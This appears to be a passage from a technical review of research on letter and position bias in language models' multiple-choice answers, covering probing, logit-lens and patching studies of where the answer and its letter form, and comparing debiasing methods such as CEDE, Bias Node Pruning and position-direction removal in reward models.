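| BBH, language tasks | 13–45% | 10–37% |
| GSM8K | 5–40% | 6–37% |
| MMLU Humanities | 6–30% | 8–31% |
| MMLU STEM | 1–15% | 0–10% |

On TruthfulQA, the probe clearly finds correct answers that the output misses, whatever the reason for its success. The results on the reasoning benchmarks are inconclusive because their ranges include 33 percent. On MMLU STEM, the knowledge probe finds the right answer for at most a slightly larger share of the model's errors than Han and colleagues' probe for the model's own answers did on its MMLU questions. The knowledge probe was trained on the answer key, but it mostly repeats the answer the model is about to output.

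A probe that is too weak could also produce such low figures. To check for this, an experimenter can add a known code for the correct option to the hidden states and retrain the probe. Han and colleagues did this with hidden states from MMLU prompts, taken before the model began to reason. Their probe recovered the correct option every time when the code was at full strength, and 88.2 percent of the time at a tenth of that strength. On the unaltered states, it predicted the model's eventual answer with 26.6 percent accuracy, close to the 25 percent expected by chance. The probe could detect the added code, but the model might represent its answer in another form or at another layer.

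Results from other readouts make it less likely that models represent many correct MMLU answers they don't give, but don't rule it out. InnerThoughts, which had access to all 80 layers of a larger model, gained 0.2 points on MMLU, and the best attention head in Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.4 points when the questions had two extra wrong options. Zheng and colleagues measured large letter preferences in older models on MMLU too, so a strong preference on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model represents correct answers it fails to give.

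## Finding the layers where the answer forms and the letter is attached

On some benchmarks, a probe can find the correct answer in a model's hidden states even when the model outputs a wrong one. The late-bias explanation also requires the model to settle on an option before the letter preference takes effect. Researchers can look for that order layer by layer with the logit lens and activation patching.

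### Following each letter through the layers

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a question, apply the logit lens to the last token after every layer, and record the logits of the option letters.
2. Reorder the options, change nothing else, and record the logits again.
3. Choose a layer, copy the last token's state from the second run into the first, and check how the output changes. Repeat this for every layer.

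The first two steps separate content from letter, as reordering did for the output scores. Suppose a question has two options, X and Y, and X is correct. Let m₁ be the logit of A minus the logit of B when X is under A, and let m₂ be the same difference when X is under B. If content and offset simply add up at a given layer, the content lead of X, c, and the offset in favour of A, o, are

c = (m₁ − m₂) / 2

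o = (m₁ + m₂) / 2

Across the layers, c shows when the content choice forms, and o shows when the preference for A appears. The table gives m₁ and m₂ for three imaginary models. All three end with a content lead of 0.5 and an offset of 1.5, so they all output A in both orders.

| Layer | Late offset | Early offset | Order affects the judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.0 and 0.0 |
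| 20 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 2.0 and 1.0 |
| 30 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 2.0 and 1.0 |

In the model with the late offset, X leads at layer 20 in both orders, and a later layer adds 1.5 to A in both runs. In the model with the early offset, A leads before the options have been compared, and there is no layer at which X leads in both orders. The last model overrates whichever option it reads first, so its preference for A appears together with its choice based on content. Only the first model fits the late-bias explanation.

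A late offset should also shift the logits by about the same amount on every question, including easy ones, though it would change the answer only when the top options are close. A shift that appeared only on hard questions would look more like a fallback for when the model is unsure. With ordinary labels, o combines letter bias and position bias. Prompts with shuffled letters, like those of Zheng and colleagues, can help separate the two.

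The third step tests cause by copying the last token's state from the second run into the first, at one layer at a time. The earliest layer where this makes the first run give the second run's answer is where that answer has reached the last token. But if a bias decides the answer, the model may output A in both runs, and then the copy can't change the letter. Researchers therefore usually copy between prompts that the model answers correctly in both option orders.

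### How the instruments can mislead

Information can start to affect the answer before the logit lens shows it. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, Wiegreffe and colleagues could change the answer by patching layer 24, but the chosen letter's logit rose most at layers 26 and 29. A content choice or a letter preference could likewise be present a few layers before the logit lens shows it.

Raw logits can also rise for reasons unrelated to the answer. Layer 31 of Olmo raises the logits of all tokens together, without changing the probabilities. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, subtracted the average logit of the four letters from each letter's logit, leaving only the differences between letters. This subtraction also hides any component that raises all four letters' logits at once.

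Patching results can be misleading. Swapping the last token's full state after the last layer always transfers the answer, because the model computes its output from that state alone, so a successful transfer there doesn't show where the answer forms. Patching can also make an important part of the network seem unimportant, because later parts may compensate for the change, as Lieberum and colleagues point out. They studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model with 80 layers. The two components with the largest direct effects on the correct letter had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them and let the rest of the network respond. They suspect that later layers weaken logits that are too strong, but they didn't investigate this.

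### Selecting an answer and promoting its letter

Lieberum and colleagues found two kinds of attention heads in Chinchilla. Content gatherers, the most prominent of which are in layer 24, bring information from the text of the correct option to the last token. Correct-letter heads, the strongest of which are in layer 40, use this information to attend to the matching letter and raise its logit. Together, 45 heads and feed-forward steps accounted for 80 percent of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. When the researchers copied all 45 outputs from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

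The layout of the prompt suggests why the model works in this order. The letter C comes before the text of option C, so the vector at C cannot contain anything about that text. A head that copies the letter C to the output therefore needs information from elsewhere that option C is the answer. Lieberum and colleagues note a partial exception. The vector at C can reflect whether option A or B already looked correct, so a head could get some information about the answer from the vectors at the letters.

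The correct-letter heads use more than an option's position in the list. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary prompts. When the labels were random capital letters, this reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Part of the mechanism that attaches the letter is therefore specific to A, B, C and D. If the mechanism works better for some letters than for others, it could produce a letter bias without any separate preference for those letters.

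Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similar sequence in smaller open models. Olmo's output letter switched when they copied the layer 24 state from one prompt into another that had the correct answer in a different position, and a single attention head was responsible. No later layer undid the change. Layer 24 was decisive for both the colour questions and HellaSwag, although Olmo was much less accurate on HellaSwag. In layers 26, 27 and 29, attention widened the gap between the chosen letter and the others, while the feed-forward steps raised all the letters' scores alike.

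In Olmo's last two layers, the correct letter's score was lower and more variable on datasets where the model did poorly than on the colour questions, even when its answer was right. A fixed preference for a letter would not vary with the dataset in this way, but weaker evidence for the answer's content could.

Tests with unusual labels show that models attach the letter in a separate stage. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle and late layers first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, even though these were not in the prompt. At layer 29, the model switched abruptly to the correct symbol. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, switched at layer 23. Patching confirmed the result for Olmo, since the state from a prompt with unusual labels decisively promoted the new symbol only from layer 29 on.

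When the options were labeled with the digits 1 to 4, the letters never gained noticeable probability, but layer 29 was again important. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched from a prompt with letters to one with digits, keeping the correct answer in the same position, and the new label took effect at layer 29 instead of layer 24. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

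### The winning place comes before the winning letter

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting networks, tested this idea directly. It used pairs of prompts that differ in both the position of the correct answer and the option labels. For instance, the first prompt might label its options A to D and list the correct answer, yellow, first, while the second labels them Q, Z, R and X and lists yellow third. The model answers A to the first and R to the second. Researchers then copy part of the model's hidden state from the second prompt into the first. If that part encodes the position, the model should now answer C, the third label in the first prompt. If it encodes the letter, the model should answer R.

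Swapping whole states gave mixed results because a state can hold both kinds of information. Mueller and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search, a method trained to find directions within the state that produce the predicted answers. The table shows the percentage of outputs that matched the prediction for place at each model's best layer.

| Model and task | Whole state | Trained directions |
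|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, colours | 77 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, colours | 68 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, colours | 99 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC-Easy (school science) | 74 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy (school science) | 72 | 84 |

In Gemma, information about the answer's position appeared first at the correct option's label, in the middle layers, and then at the last token. This is good evidence that the model computes the answer's position and uses it to look up the letter.

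The result for the letter gives little information about timing, because the trained directions isolated the letter in nearly every layer. This is unsurprising at the label token, since the letter is the token itself. The search for the letter could also use half of the state's dimensions, compared with 16 directions for the place. Mueller and colleagues removed every question that a model got wrong in either version, and they list studying failures as a possible extension.

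Wong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with probes in January 2026. They trained probes on ARC-Easy to identify the winning option in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. In the training prompts, the first option was always A, so a probe could learn either the option's position or its letter. They then tested the same probes on prompts where the letters were reassigned at random but the option texts stayed in place.

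In the middle layers, the probes just after the last option still identified the winning option's position but not the new letter. Near the answer, probes in the late layers identified the new letter with almost perfect accuracy but no longer identified the position.

In this result, "later" can mean further along the text or deeper in the network. The two are linked because attention in each layer reads the other tokens' outputs from the layer below. If a representation of the winning option's position forms at the end of the option list in layer 15, it can reach the last token in layer 16 at the earliest. A choice made early in the text can therefore appear only fairly deep in the network at the token that produces the answer.

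However, using patching to change the winner's place at the end of the list hardly affected the answer. To see what the model does use, Wong and colleagues patched the line break after each option. They measured how far the patch restored the letter that was correct in the first prompt, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete restoration). They copied either the full state or only a single number, the score of a probe trained to tell correct options from incorrect ones.

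| Moved between prompts | Copied between options with the same | Llama, score only | Llama, full state | Qwen3, score only | Qwen3, full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | text | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Letters | letter | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Texts | text | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Texts | letter | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The score had an effect only when it was copied between options with the same letter. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the score is tied to the letter, but a score unrelated to letters would behave the same way. Suppose white is the correct option and grey is a wrong one. White is under A and grey under B in the first prompt, and they swap places in the second. Copying white's score from the first prompt onto white in the second changes nothing, because white's score there is already high. Copying by letter puts white's high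 score on grey and grey's low score on white, so the model now prefers grey, the option under A. The experiment does show that a score of correctness at each option affects the answer.

When only the letters had moved, copying the full state after "white" from the original prompt onto the state after "white" in the relettered prompt brought back the old letter completely in Llama and mostly in Qwen3. The option text was the same in both prompts, so the copied state must have carried the letter. The binding between an option and its letter evidently exists as soon as the model has read the option, but the winning option's letter reaches the last token late.

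### Why a mark on each option is not enough

The effect of the correctness score suggests a simple mechanism in which the model scores each option for correctness as it reads it, then outputs the letter of the option with the highest score. Researchers call this score a correct-answer feature. If this were the main mechanism, the model would finish judging the content before it began to produce a letter, as the late-bias explanation requires.

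Marking each option as right or wrong when the model reads it can't be the main mechanism in general, because a token has access only to the text before it. Suppose the question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, and the options are rock and then paper. At the end of "rock", the model can't tell whether that option is correct, because the answer depends on the next option. If a prompt gives the options before the question, the model can't meaningfully mark any option when it reads it.

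Llama 3 models can answer many questions that come after their options, and nearly the same attention heads contribute most to the correct letter as in ordinary prompts. This is evidence against the idea that models use the marks whenever they can and switch to another method when the question comes after the options. It isn't conclusive, since the same heads could read a mark in one case and something else in the other. The comparison also covers only the heads closest to the output, not the computation before them.

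An attention head can find the answer without the marks by comparing the question with the options at the last token. Tulchinskii and colleagues' query-key score measures this kind of comparison. Marks made earlier could still help, which would fit Wong and colleagues' patching results.

Where the model makes the comparison matters for the late-bias explanation. If it does so at the last token, it chooses the content and looks up the letter at the same token, perhaps only a few layers apart. Any influence of position on the comparison would then distort the choice of content itself.

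### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

The late-bias explanation assumes that the middle layers can be right when the output is wrong. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) describes the reverse, where middle layers favour the wrong answer and later layers correct it. The paper is a July preprint by one independent researcher, and other groups have not yet confirmed its findings.

Deng wrote 278 pairs of short contexts that differ in a single element, such as a negation, so that the correct answer switches between two candidate words. A pair of this kind might be "The door is locked" and "The door is not locked", with "closed" and "open" as candidates. At every layer, the logit lens gives the difference between the two words' logits in each context, and Deng subtracts one difference from the other:

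DiD = (difference in the first context) − (difference in the second context)

This is the calculation for c above without the division by two. A constant preference for one of the words cancels out, so it can't explain a wrong value in the middle layers. The wrong-dip is Deng's name for the largest swing away from the final answer between 25 and 90 percent of the network's depth.

The logit lens alone can't establish that the dip is real, so Deng also transplanted middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and checked which word the model then favoured. In Llama-3-8B, the lens gave a dip of 0.72 and the transplant gave 0.023, about a thirtieth as much. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, tested on a different set of items, the dips were 0.487 and 0.129. The lens exaggerated the effect in both models, but far more in Llama, so comparing model families by the lens alone would have been badly wrong.

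A tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, shrank the dip when it was trained on the same kind of material, but the dip returned when the lens was trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first version had learned to remove the effect it was meant to measure.

Transplants can also mislead. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) addresses a bias in these readings: a model may report the attribute that usually goes with a noun instead of the one given in the context. For example, it might call a banana yellow even though the transplanted state came from a text about a green one.

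Deng tested whether late layers correct the answer by removing what the last 15 percent of the layers add to the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the negation items fell only from 98 to 95 percent. The answer changed on 11.0 percent of the items in the third with the largest dips and on none in the third with the smallest. On a second task, about who did what to whom, it changed on 29.3 percent of the items in the top third and 3.4 percent in the bottom third.

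These results support a late correction for some items, but the answers to most items with a large dip stayed the same without the last layers. For those items, either the correction happened earlier or the dip had little influence on the answer.

Deng measures the dip against the model's final output, and the models got at least 97 percent of the pairs right. When the final answer is correct, any swing away from it is towards the wrong one, so the design could hardly have found the opposite pattern, in which a correct intermediate choice gives way to a wrong letter. Studying those errors would need a separate experiment. Deng's result does undermine the habit of treating a middle layer's preference as what the model "really" thinks, since in these cases the middle layer favoured the wrong answer and the final output was right.

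### Asking for a letter and scoring the text

Deng also tested 96 pairs of short natural-language scenarios, each with two lettered options. In one readout, the model generated its answer freely and a rule extracted A or B from it. The other, called the semantic readout, summed the log-probabilities of each option's full text. Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 0.542 with extracted letters to 0.854 with the semantic readout, while Qwen-7B's rose only from 0.688 to 0.719.

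The 31-point gap in Llama suggests that the model often favoured the right content but did not output its label, though part of the gap may come from the scoring. The semantic readout compares the two members of a pair, which cancels any constant preference and means that a guessing model scores 50 percent. If the free answers counted only when both members of the pair were right, guessing would score 25 percent. Free generation can also fail because the model doesn't answer in the expected form.

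When Deng damaged the networks, most of the answers that changed under a label readout were on items where the semantic readout dipped slightly. Deng takes this to mean that binding labels weakly is a separate failure from preferring the wrong content. Both failures can occur without a preference for the letter A or B.

The two readouts also differed in the middle layers, where the dips were about five times as large when measured on the option texts as when measured on the labels. An experimenter who tracks only the letters could therefore miss much of the model's preference based on the options' content in those layers, whether that preference is right or wrong.

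### Preferences that appear before the last layers

Some surface preferences appear inside the network, several of them early. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Wiegreffe and colleagues found a fairly strong preference for A at layer 20, but from layer 22 on, the four letters developed similarly. The model answered these questions correctly, so the content overrode the earlier letter preference.

In Wong and colleagues' two models, the state at the first option's letter differed from the states at the other letters, perhaps because the model has no earlier option to compare the first one with. Rearranging the letters changed the layout of these states considerably in Qwen3 8B, while in the Llama model the states depended more on position in the list. The two models may therefore mix letter and position to different degrees long before they produce an answer. Wong and colleagues didn't test whether any of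 this biases the models' answers.

The clearest case of a correct choice giving way to a wrong one involves option length. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) applies the logit lens to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text, on questions with a short correct option and long wrong ones. On average, the long options overtook the correct one around layer 14. In one example, the correct option led in the early layers, a long option first took the lead at layer 7, and the choice stopped changing after layer 25. The final probabilities were 0.65 for the long option and 0.31 for the correct one.

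The answer shifts from right to wrong, as the late-bias explanation predicts, but the shift happens in the middle of the network. It is also caused by a property of the options' text, so a fixed offset on letters could not produce it. The lead in the first few layers is somewhat doubtful, because the lens is least reliable where the state is furthest from the output.

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, is strongly biased toward the letter A. *Anchored Answers* (2024) uses the logit lens to trace this bias to particular feed-forward vectors and attention heads.

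### A late letter stage and a late letter bias

For questions that models answer correctly, it is fairly well established that the position of the chosen option becomes available before its letter reaches the last token. Studies using patching, trained directions and probes agree on this order across several model families. How late the letter arrives depends on the model and the labels. Chinchilla's strongest correct-letter head is halfway through the network. Olmo's decisive layer is three quarters of the way through, and with unusual labels its switch comes at about nine tenths.

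Any model that first chooses an option and then looks up its label needs a late stage that produces the letter, even if the model has no letter bias. A wrong letter would gain its lead in these late layers whether a bias acted there, the layers passed on a choice that an earlier bias had distorted, or the lookup failed.

Telling these cases apart requires measuring c and o at each layer, on questions where reordering the options turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the bias acts late, c should favour the correct option in both orders until o rises by a similar amount on all questions. Mueller et al. and Wiegreffe et al. analysed only correct answers, so their evidence about the order of the stages cannot show which case produces the errors.

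## Removing the preference by changing activations or weights

If particular parts of a network produce the letter preference, changing those parts should weaken it without damaging the model's judgement of the options. The location of those parts might also show whether the preference takes effect late in the network. Researchers have tried this on GPT-2, on several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and on reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training.

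### GPT-2's preference for A

All four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, tend to answer A. *Anchored Answers* measured this on five sets of questions, using only those where A was wrong. GPT-2 Large chose A on 97.6 to 100 percent of them, depending on the set, and GPT-2 Small on 32 to 63 percent. The preference also appeared when the options were random words or characters.

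The study looked for the cause mainly in the feed-forward steps. Each of these adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream:

feed-forward output = Σ kₙ vₙ

The value vectors vₙ are trained weights, so they are the same for every prompt, while the coefficients kₙ depend on the current state. A value vector that points towards A therefore raises the logit of A whenever its coefficient is large.

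To find such vectors, the study applied the logit lens to each feed-forward output at the last token and selected the layers that most strongly favoured A over the correct letter. Within those layers, it took the ten vectors with the largest contributions and kept any that put A more than 4 logits ahead of the correct letter. One vector in GPT-2 Large met this condition every time. The tokens it promotes most are "A", "An" and "Aires". A similar search found attention heads that favoured A. Layer numbers in the table start at 0.

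| GPT-2 model | All layers | Feed-forward layers favouring A most | Layers of the main attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0–11 | 9 | 8, 10 |
| Medium | 0–23 | 20 | 18, 20 |
| Large | 0–35 | 34 | 23, 30 |
| XL | 0–47 | 37, 38, 44 | 31, 34 |

These layers are all in the last 40 percent of the network. The final layer or two pushed towards the correct letter instead, but not enough to overcome A's existing lead.

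The study then edited the value vectors it had found:

new v = v − u(A) + 8 u(correct letter)

Here u(A) is the row of the output matrix that produces A's logit. Editing a single vector gave GPT-2 Small 100 percent accuracy on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA.

Those scores are not a fair test of removing the bias. The test used only questions that the model had wrongly answered with A, so accuracy started at zero and any push away from A could only raise it. The formula also adds the direction of the correct letter, so the edit appears to have used the answer key for each question. A single fixed edit can't favour B on one question and D on the next, and a model as small as GPT-2 Small doesn't know the answers to all these science questions.

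Varying the strength of the added direction supports this reading. Reducing the 8 in the formula to 6 lowered GPT-2 Medium's accuracy from 56.8 to 29.3 percent on ARC-Challenge and from 26.9 to 4.9 percent on CommonsenseQA, although the edit subtracted as much of A as before. Most of the accuracy must therefore have come from adding the correct letter.

The study also edited attention heads, swapping what a head drew from the letter A with what it drew from the correct letter, which again requires the answer key. In GPT-2 Medium, this fixed about 92 percent of the errors on one task but only 24 percent on ARC-Challenge. In GPT-2 XL, editing the two heads fixed at most 13 percent on any task. The study concludes that feed-forward steps matter more than attention, but the comparison favours the feed-forward steps because only their edit added a strong push towards the right answer.

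The edited models could still do two sentence-completion tasks that GPT-2 is known to handle well. They supplied the right name 79 to 91 percent of the time and a valid year at least 96 percent of the time. *Anchored Answers* reports that the edit somewhat harms these abilities.

### CEDE and the heads that read the labels

Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, replaced the labels A, B, C and D with Roman numerals, digits, or x1 to x4, while keeping each question and the order of its options the same. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU was 36.5 percent with letters and 25.5 percent with Roman numerals, about what guessing would give. On RACE-Middle, a set of reading questions from school exams, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 54.5 percent.

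Yang and colleagues call this option symbol bias, but it differs from preferring one letter. A model could choose A, B, C and D equally often and still fail to link Roman numerals to their options, or it could handle every set of labels equally well and always favour the first label in each. They compare accuracy across sets of labels, which doesn't show whether the model favours any one label within a set.

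To find the attention heads involved, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes one component and holds others fixed. They ran the model on a reference prompt and on a copy with different labels. They then repeated the reference run with one head's activation taken from the relabelled run and recorded the logit of the correct answer. The head's effect is

effect = (patched logit − reference logit) / (reference logit − relabelled logit)

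Suppose the logit is 10 in the reference run, 5 in the relabelled run and 9.7 after patching one head. The effect is −0.3 / 5 = −0.06, so this head accounts for 6 percent of the drop from 10 to 5. Yang and colleagues counted a head as key if its effect was below −0.04.

Only a few of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads passed, nearly all of them in layers 15 to 25 of 32, which Yang and colleagues call the middle layers. At the last token, the two strongest heads, in layers 18 and 24, attended mainly to the option labels. The head in layer 18 attended most to the label the model then gave as its answer. Heads with weaker effects spread their attention over the question and option text.

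This description closely matches the correct-letter heads that Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla. The method would select such heads even in an unbiased model, because a head that normally copies A to the output has nothing to copy when the relabelled prompt contains no A, so patching it lowers the logit of A. Path patching between sets of labels therefore finds heads that handle labels, but it doesn't show whether they cause wrong answers.

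For a more direct test, Yang and colleagues set the 32 heads with the largest effects to zero and measured accuracy again. The table shows accuracies in percent and includes CEDE, their steering method. RACE-High contains harder reading questions than RACE-Middle.

| Labels | MMLU, unchanged | Heads silenced | CEDE | RACE-High, unchanged | Heads silenced | CEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–D | 36.5 | 34.5 | 38.1 | 39.4 | 40.8 | 40.6 |
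| i–iv | 25.5 | 32.5 | 35.9 | 27.2 | 31.6 | 32.5 |
| 1–4 | 37.6 | 38.8 | 38.1 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 34.0 |
| x1–x4 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 39.5 | 41.2 | 42.2 | 42.7 |

Yang and colleagues treat the slight improvement after silencing these heads as evidence that the heads cause the bias. Silencing them raised average accuracy across all four sets of labels and all three benchmarks from 36.6 to 37.8 percent. But the whole gain came from Roman numerals, and accuracy with the other labels fell by an average of 0.7 points. With the labels A to D, accuracy rose on RACE-High and fell on MMLU and RACE-Middle. The heads seem to interfere when the labels are Roman numerals, but the evidence that they do more harm than good with A to D is weak.

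### How CEDE steers the heads

CEDE stands for causal effect driven debiasing. It assumes that each head's activation is the sum of a bias vector, which is much the same for every question, and an answer vector, which depends on the question. Averaged over many questions, the answer vectors should cancel and leave the bias. Yang and colleagues estimated this average from 1,000 questions with all four sets of labels, then changed each activation v during the run:

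new v = v + α e (v − average v)

The weight e comes from the head's causal effect, and α was 20. A rearrangement makes clear what this does:

new v = average v + (1 + α e)(v − average v)

CEDE enlarges the question-specific part and leaves the average, which is supposed to be the bias, unchanged. If a head's push towards A averages 3.0 and is 3.2 on one question, then with α_e = 20 the new value is 3.0 + 21 × 0.2 = 7.2. The constant push of 3.0 remains, but it is now a smaller share of the total.

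The weights are probably all close to 1. Yang and colleagues compute them by passing the causal effects through a softmax and multiplying by the number of heads, and a softmax gives nearly equal outputs when its inputs are all small fractions. Unless they entered the effects as percentages, the rule would multiply the question-specific part of each head by about 21.

CEDE raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of labels and benchmark. With the labels A to D, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MMLU, 2.1 on RACE-Middle and 1.2 on RACE-High, and with Roman numerals it rose by between 5 and 13 points. The gap between the best and worst labels on MMLU shrank from 13.5 points to 3.7. The improvement mostly remained when the prompt included a worked example.

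A stronger content signal could produce these gains either in a model whose letter preference outweighed a correct judgement or in one that bound options to labels too weakly. Yang and colleagues favour weak binding as the underlying problem, and argue that only changes to pre-training would fully solve it.

### Bias Node Pruning

Choi and colleagues change the weights permanently. Their method, Bias Node Pruning, begins by asking each question in every possible order of its options. For each question, they subtract the average hidden state when the model is right from the average when it is wrong:

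b = average state on wrong answers − average state on right answers

They average b over 32 questions, using only questions that the model answers correctly in half to two thirds of the option orders. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, so this takes 24 × 32 = 768 runs. It also requires the answer key.

The question and options stay the same, so the subtraction should cancel most of their content, but the difference still contains more than a preference. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct tends to choose D when it is wrong, so b will partly encode that the model is about to output D. It may also encode that the model is less sure of its answer.

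The method then treats the final state as an unbiased state D(x) plus b. The output matrix W turns this into logits:

(D(x) + b) W = D(x) W + b W

To weaken the second term, Choi and colleagues score each coordinate i of the state by multiplying bᵢ by the sum of its row in W. They set the rows with the highest scores to zero, so those coordinates no longer affect any token. They zero 32 of the 4,096 rows in Llama-3 and Mistral-7B, and 128 in Bloomz-7b1, an older open multilingual model.

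Choi and colleagues report removing 0.002 percent of Llama-3's weights in one place and about 0.05 percent in another. The second figure is right. Each row has one weight per vocabulary token, or about 128,000, so 32 rows contain about 4.1 million of the model's 8 billion weights.

The scoring rule is odd because it adds up a coordinate's effect on the whole vocabulary, not just on the option letters. If a coordinate raised D and lowered A by the same amount, those two effects would cancel in the score, even though they could change the answer. The rule would also give a high score to a coordinate that raised every token equally, which can't change the answer.

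Pruning nevertheless helped two of the three models. The table shows percent accuracy on ARC-Challenge, then CKLD, which is lower when there is less bias.

| Method | Llama-3 8B | Bloomz 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 52.3 (0.494) | 43.9 (0.283) | 67.4 (0.040) |
| Pruning | 56.7 (0.302) | 46.8 (0.191) | 67.2 (0.040) |
| Extra option | 60.7 (0.231) | 48.9 (0.147) | 69.8 (0.019) |
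| Both | 65.3 (0.124) | 48.8 (0.088) | 69.5 (0.019) |

Mistral had much less bias to remove on ARC-Challenge, but pruning also left its bias unchanged on MMLU-Redux, a corrected part of MMLU, where its CKLD stayed at 0.186. Llama-3's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge still rose from 53.2 to 57.4 percent across eight repetitions with the options shuffled.

Llama-3's largest gain came from combining pruning with the extra option, which raised its accuracy on ARC-Challenge to 65.3 percent. But the unchanged model reached 65.7 percent when Choi and colleagues scored its written answers instead of its logits. The two methods may therefore have fixed a problem that exists mostly in the logit scoring.

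### An extra option that can't win

The companion method, Auxiliary Option Injection, adds "I don't know" to the end of the list. The scoring rule ignores this option and takes the most probable of the original letters. Bias is stronger among wrong answers, so Choi and colleagues reasoned that giving the model a way to express uncertainty might reduce the bias. In surveys of people, such an option can improve data quality.

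Another explanation is that the extra option absorbs a preference for the last position. Llama-3 favours D, so adding a fifth option could draw that preference away from the real answers. If so, Bloomz, which favours A, should benefit most when the extra option comes first. But Bloomz scored 44.2 percent on ARC-Challenge with the option first, close to its original 43.9, and 48.9 percent with it last. Absorption doesn't explain this pattern, though it could still contribute in Llama-3.

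The wording of the extra option can matter a great deal. When it read "I know the answer", Mistral's accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell from 46.4 to 9.7 percent, far below guessing. Adding more copies of "I don't know" had mixed effects. Llama-3 reached 72.4 percent on ARC-Challenge with four copies, but Bloomz did worse with four than with one.

The method changes only the prompt, so it also works on closed models. It raised Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 36.4 to 47.0 percent and reduced CKLD from 0.331 to 0.023. On MMLU-Redux, Claude 3 Haiku and the larger Claude 3 Sonnet became slightly less accurate.

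### Removing position from reward models

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and scores the response with a single number. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so a reward model's position preference could pass to the chatbot. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions. They scored a response for each option, such as "The answer is B. grey", and counted the highest-scoring response as the model's choice. They repeated this with the correct option in each of the four positions.

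To find the directions that carry position, they saved the final-layer state at the last token of correct responses. They subtracted the average state for other places from the average for the place of interest, and made the resulting directions p₁, p₂ and so on perpendicular to each other. The correction subtracts everything that lies along them:

new h = h − Σ (pₖ · h) pₖ

The next table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the four places, in percentage points, before and after this correction. GSM8K-MC is a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. Each of the four newer models is named after its developer and the language model it is built on.

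| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 → 4.3 | 15.0 → 7.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 → 16.0 | 1.4 → 1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 → 6.4 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 → 7.9 | 5.3 → 4.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 → 7.7 | 0.8 → 0.9 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, strongly favoured the last place, and the correction removed most of that preference. The other four favoured the first place over the last, and the correction changed their preference little or not at all. In a separate test, DeBERTa preferred a correct arithmetic solution to an incorrect one only 49.5 percent of the time, so it may have had little knowledge that removing the position preference could recover.

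If the reward is a linear function of the final state, removing these directions should cancel any fixed bonus that the correct response gets from its position. In the newer models, most of the unevenness remained, so such a bonus can't explain it. The effect of position may vary from question to question, or it may act mainly on the rewards of wrong responses. Fein and colleagues note that some models can encode the same bias along several directions.

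Fein and colleagues also listed the options in a sentence without letters. DeBERTa's accuracy on arithmetic problems differed by 37.2 points between the first and last positions, and the correction reduced this gap to 8.7. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap fell only from 24.3 to 19.1. These models can evidently prefer certain positions even without letters.

### Internal changes compared with output correction

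Unlike the output corrections, most of the internal methods need access to the model's activations or weights, and several also need an answer key. The table compares them with PriDe, which estimates a prior from a few reordered questions and divides it out.

| Method | Preparation | Access | Transfer | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe | A sample of reordered questions, no answer key | Letter probabilities | The prior carries over to other subjects, with some loss between distant ones | None outside the test, since the model is unchanged |
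| CEDE | Patching every head, then averaging over 1,000 questions | Activations during every run | Detailed tests on one model, with four sets of labels | Slightly lower accuracy with digits on RACE-Middle |
| Bias Node Pruning | 768 runs for 32 four-option questions, with an answer key | Output weights | One benchmark's bias vector works on others | Worse summaries |
| Extra option | None | Prompt only | Helps some closed models | Wrong wording can ruin accuracy |
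| Direction removal | About 500 questions per benchmark, or more, with an answer key | Final hidden state | Large effect in one of five models | Small loss on a general test |

Once set up, pruning and direction removal add almost no compute to a run, but PriDe with a small sample adds nearly as little. Choi and colleagues compared pruning with worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and another decoding method. Yang and colleagues compared CEDE with silencing heads or replacing their activations with the average. Their results therefore don't show whether pruning or CEDE beats PriDe or cyclic averaging.

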